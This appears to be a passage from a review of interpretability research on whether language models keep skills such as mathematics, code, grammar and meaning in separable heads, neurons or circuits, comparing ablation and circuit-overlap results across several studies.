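Here y lists the accuracy in each evaluation and β₀ is the baseline. Each entry of Φ is 1 if a head was off in an evaluation and 0 otherwise, x contains the unknown effect of each head, and ε covers everything else, including interactions between heads. There are far more unknown effects than evaluations, so the fit includes a penalty on the total size of x, which sets most effects to zero. The method then selects the five heads with the most negative effects. Because other heads are also off in every evaluation, the method might detect a head whose backup is off, which would be missed by turning off one head at a time.

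The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on a capability after Bair and colleagues zeroed its five heads. The last column gives the largest average loss in any of the six models on four general benchmarks:

| Capability | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Largest general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 60.5 | 23.3 | 1.3 |
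| Writing code | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 73.0 | 36.0 | 80.0 | 21.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 32.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 | 3.6 |

The heads probably serve mathematics rather than long answers. The mathematics problems require a worked answer and the general benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so comparing the two can't rule out an effect of answer length. But removing the same heads from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on arithmetic questions that the researchers scored as multiple choice. Two of the heads accounted for most of this drop, and earlier research had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

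The search also found what Bair and colleagues call universal heads, whose removal harms performance on many tasks. Removing one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model began to repeat sentences or to return the same program for every request. All three Llama models and two of the Qwen models had such heads, always in the first two layers.

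The small general losses in the table are less surprising because the researchers excluded universal heads, whose removal is known to cause large general losses. However, they reported no universal heads in the smallest Qwen model, and removing its mathematics heads still lowered mathematics scores by 31.7 points and general benchmark scores by only 0.7. The exclusion therefore can't explain all of the selectivity.

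Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads. The table only partly supports this. Among the Llama models, larger models lost more on code, but among the Qwen models, the smallest lost the most on code and the largest lost the least on mathematics.

### Skills that share neurons but not directions

The same neurons can serve two skills and still carry the signals for each separately. In the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues, for example, only removing weighted mixtures of neurons revealed a double dissociation. A poor choice of neurons was not the problem, because a search for the best division of neurons between the two tasks raised the index of double dissociation only from 0 to 0.08. Rotating the space of activity, which allows mixtures but keeps them at right angles, raised it to 0.37, close to the 0.47 that less constrained mixtures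 gave.

They applied the same idea to syntax and meaning in language models, but judged the result by retrieval rather than knockout. They trained one group of directions to stay similar for sentences with the same grammatical structure, and another to stay similar for paraphrases. Each group then had to pick out the one matching sentence among 70 that matched in the wrong respect. The selectivity score for syntax was

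(R_syntax − R_meaning) / R_syntax,

where R is the share of grammatical matches that each group of directions retrieved. The score for meaning has the same form.

Dividing up individual neurons gave scores of 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning. Rotation gave 0.85 and 0.67, and a more flexible linear mixture gave 0.94 and 0.66. (These scores are for GPT-2 XL according to the paper's text, but for Pythia 410M according to the table's caption.) The model's activity therefore contains information about syntax and meaning in largely separate directions. Testing whether the model also uses that information separately would require removing one group of directions and measuring the effect on grammar and comprehension. Saha and colleagues name such behavioural tests as a next step.

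Cutting a single connection may be too coarse to separate two functions, even when the graph is fine-grained. The connection from one attention head to one MLP block carries a vector with components along many directions. If the model uses one direction for grammar and another for meaning, cutting the connection removes both.

### What overlap can and can't show

Researchers often compare circuits by their overlap (the number of units in both divided by the number in either), since this requires no further knockouts. Among the circuits of Hanna and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Nearly all the overlaps were higher than expected between random circuits of the same sizes, even though the medians look low.

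The measure is also hard to interpret when circuits differ in size. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections and the one for questions about coloured objects 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00 ≈ 0.24. Suppose the measured overlap were 0.11. The shared connections would then make up

0.11 · (0.71 + 3.00)/(1 + 0.11) ≈ 0.37%

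of the model, or about half of the smaller circuit. Cutting a connection chosen at random from the agreement circuit would have an even chance of hitting one that the other task's circuit also contains.

Even a small overlap between subnetworks can matter a great deal. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons of two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, which means that sets of equal size shared about 23% of their neurons. Yet removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy on the other by 25.9 points on average. The neurons that weren't shared may have contributed to that drop, but either way the two tasks were far from independent, even though most of their neurons differed.

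Low overlap can also result from the extraction process, since repeated searches for the same task may select different connections. The choice of method can affect overlap more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits made of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by 0.23 for the same task, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

High overlap is also ambiguous. According to Li and Subramani, a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 medium are also used for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks may share a procedure, such as finding an item in the prompt and copying it, or the heads may be needed for almost any task. Overlap alone can't show which explanation is right, but measuring a knockout's effect on an unrelated task can.

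### Combining subnetworks

If two skills are modular, combining their subnetworks should preserve both. Yu and colleagues merged the masks of sheaves for different tasks and found that the combined subnetworks mostly kept both skills. In 2025, Mondorf, Wold and Plank studied operations that edit strings of symbols. Li and Subramani report that similar operations had overlapping circuits and that combined circuits could represent more complex operations.

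Successful merging shows that the connections added for one skill don't interfere much with the other. This is informative because models contain parts that work against the right answer, and merging could have brought some back. But successful merging doesn't show that the skills are separable. If skills A and B used exactly the same connections, the merged subnetwork would be identical to both originals and would perform both tasks. A test of separability would cut the connections that only A contributed to the merged subnetwork and check whether it can still perform B.

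### One task name, several mechanisms

A cross-task comparison assumes that each task is a single skill, but the prompts in a task may have little in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* argues that a model may use several mechanisms for one named task, so a circuit extracted from all of the task's prompts can be a mixture of them.

Cutting a connection would lower accuracy less on its own task if the model used different mechanisms for different prompts in that task. Suppose the model uses one mechanism on half of the prompts and another on the rest. If cutting a connection in the first mechanism lowers accuracy by 40 points on the prompts that use it, accuracy on the whole task drops by only 20 points. If a second task consists entirely of prompts that use the first mechanism, the same cut would lower accuracy on that task by 40 points. The connection would then seem more important to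 the second task than to its own task.

Mixed prompts also affect which units enter the circuit. Li and Subramani kept a unit only if it ranked highly on at least half of the prompts. If a task used three mechanisms equally often, a neuron that served just one of them would rank highly on about a third of the prompts and be left out. The circuit would then consist mainly of neurons that respond to what all the prompts have in common.

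Something like this seems to happen on IOI, where removing the neuron circuits left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 sparse autoencoder features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts also left accuracy at 100%. But removing the features that ranked highest on each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

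Tasks on different subjects can also rely on one mechanism because they have the same format. Bair and colleagues tested the two smaller Llama models on MMLU, a broad exam, and on questions about hazards in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing a single head lowered accuracy on both tests to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, but had little effect on three other general benchmarks. The head seems to be used for multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, whatever their subject. Comparing two such subjects would have suggested that they rely on the same knowledge, but they may instead share a way of choosing among the letters A to D.

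### Why the studies disagree

The share of the model that a researcher removes explains much of the disagreement, because larger sets include more units that many tasks need. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues did 12.9 times as much damage within domains as across them when they removed the top 0.05% of neurons for each task, but only 2.6 times as much when they removed the top 5%. In Li and Subramani's study, the specificity gap for neurons selected with EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they raised the share kept for each prompt from 10% to 30%.

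The difference in circuit size also helps to reconcile the two studies that removed attention heads. Bair and colleagues removed five heads and no MLP blocks, while the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from Llama-3.2-3B contained about 60 parts, including most of the MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of parts, the addition circuit was specific to its task in most of the models. The five mathematics heads, the parts exclusive to addition, and the large drops within formal reasoning all suggest that arithmetic is a comparatively separable skill.

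The studies also count damage differently. If removing the ARC Challenge circuit lowers performance on ARC Easy, Li and Subramani's gap for ARC Easy shrinks, which counts against specificity. Han and colleagues would treat the same result as damage within a domain, which counts in favour of modularity. Both interpretations can be right, because a model may have a module for science questions without having one for each level of difficulty.

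The extraction method also affects how task-specific a subnetwork appears. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Li and Subramani summed scores over the whole prompt, which may favour units that process the text and are therefore useful for many tasks.

One remaining disagreement is over how much removing a task's subnetwork damages unrelated tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuits contained about 0.9% of the neurons on average, and four of the tasks lost more than a quarter of their accuracy when another task's circuit was removed. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 1% of neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only about 6 points. Larger models may separate their skills better, but the two experiments also used different tasks and replacement values. Half of Li and Subramani's tasks were multiple choice, so different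 tasks often had the same format.

Studies also disagree about whether grammar has its own module. Han and colleagues found that language neurons were the most selective, overlapping by 9.9% within the domain and 1.0% with other domains. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for formal tasks overlapped hardly more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks, although they did better on each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits were much larger, and the contrast in overlap also weakened in Han and colleagues' data as the neuron sets grew. Six of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks came from a single collection of grammar tests, which could have increased the overlap within the domain. Running both sets of tasks through the same models, with circuits of equal size, would show which of these differences matters.
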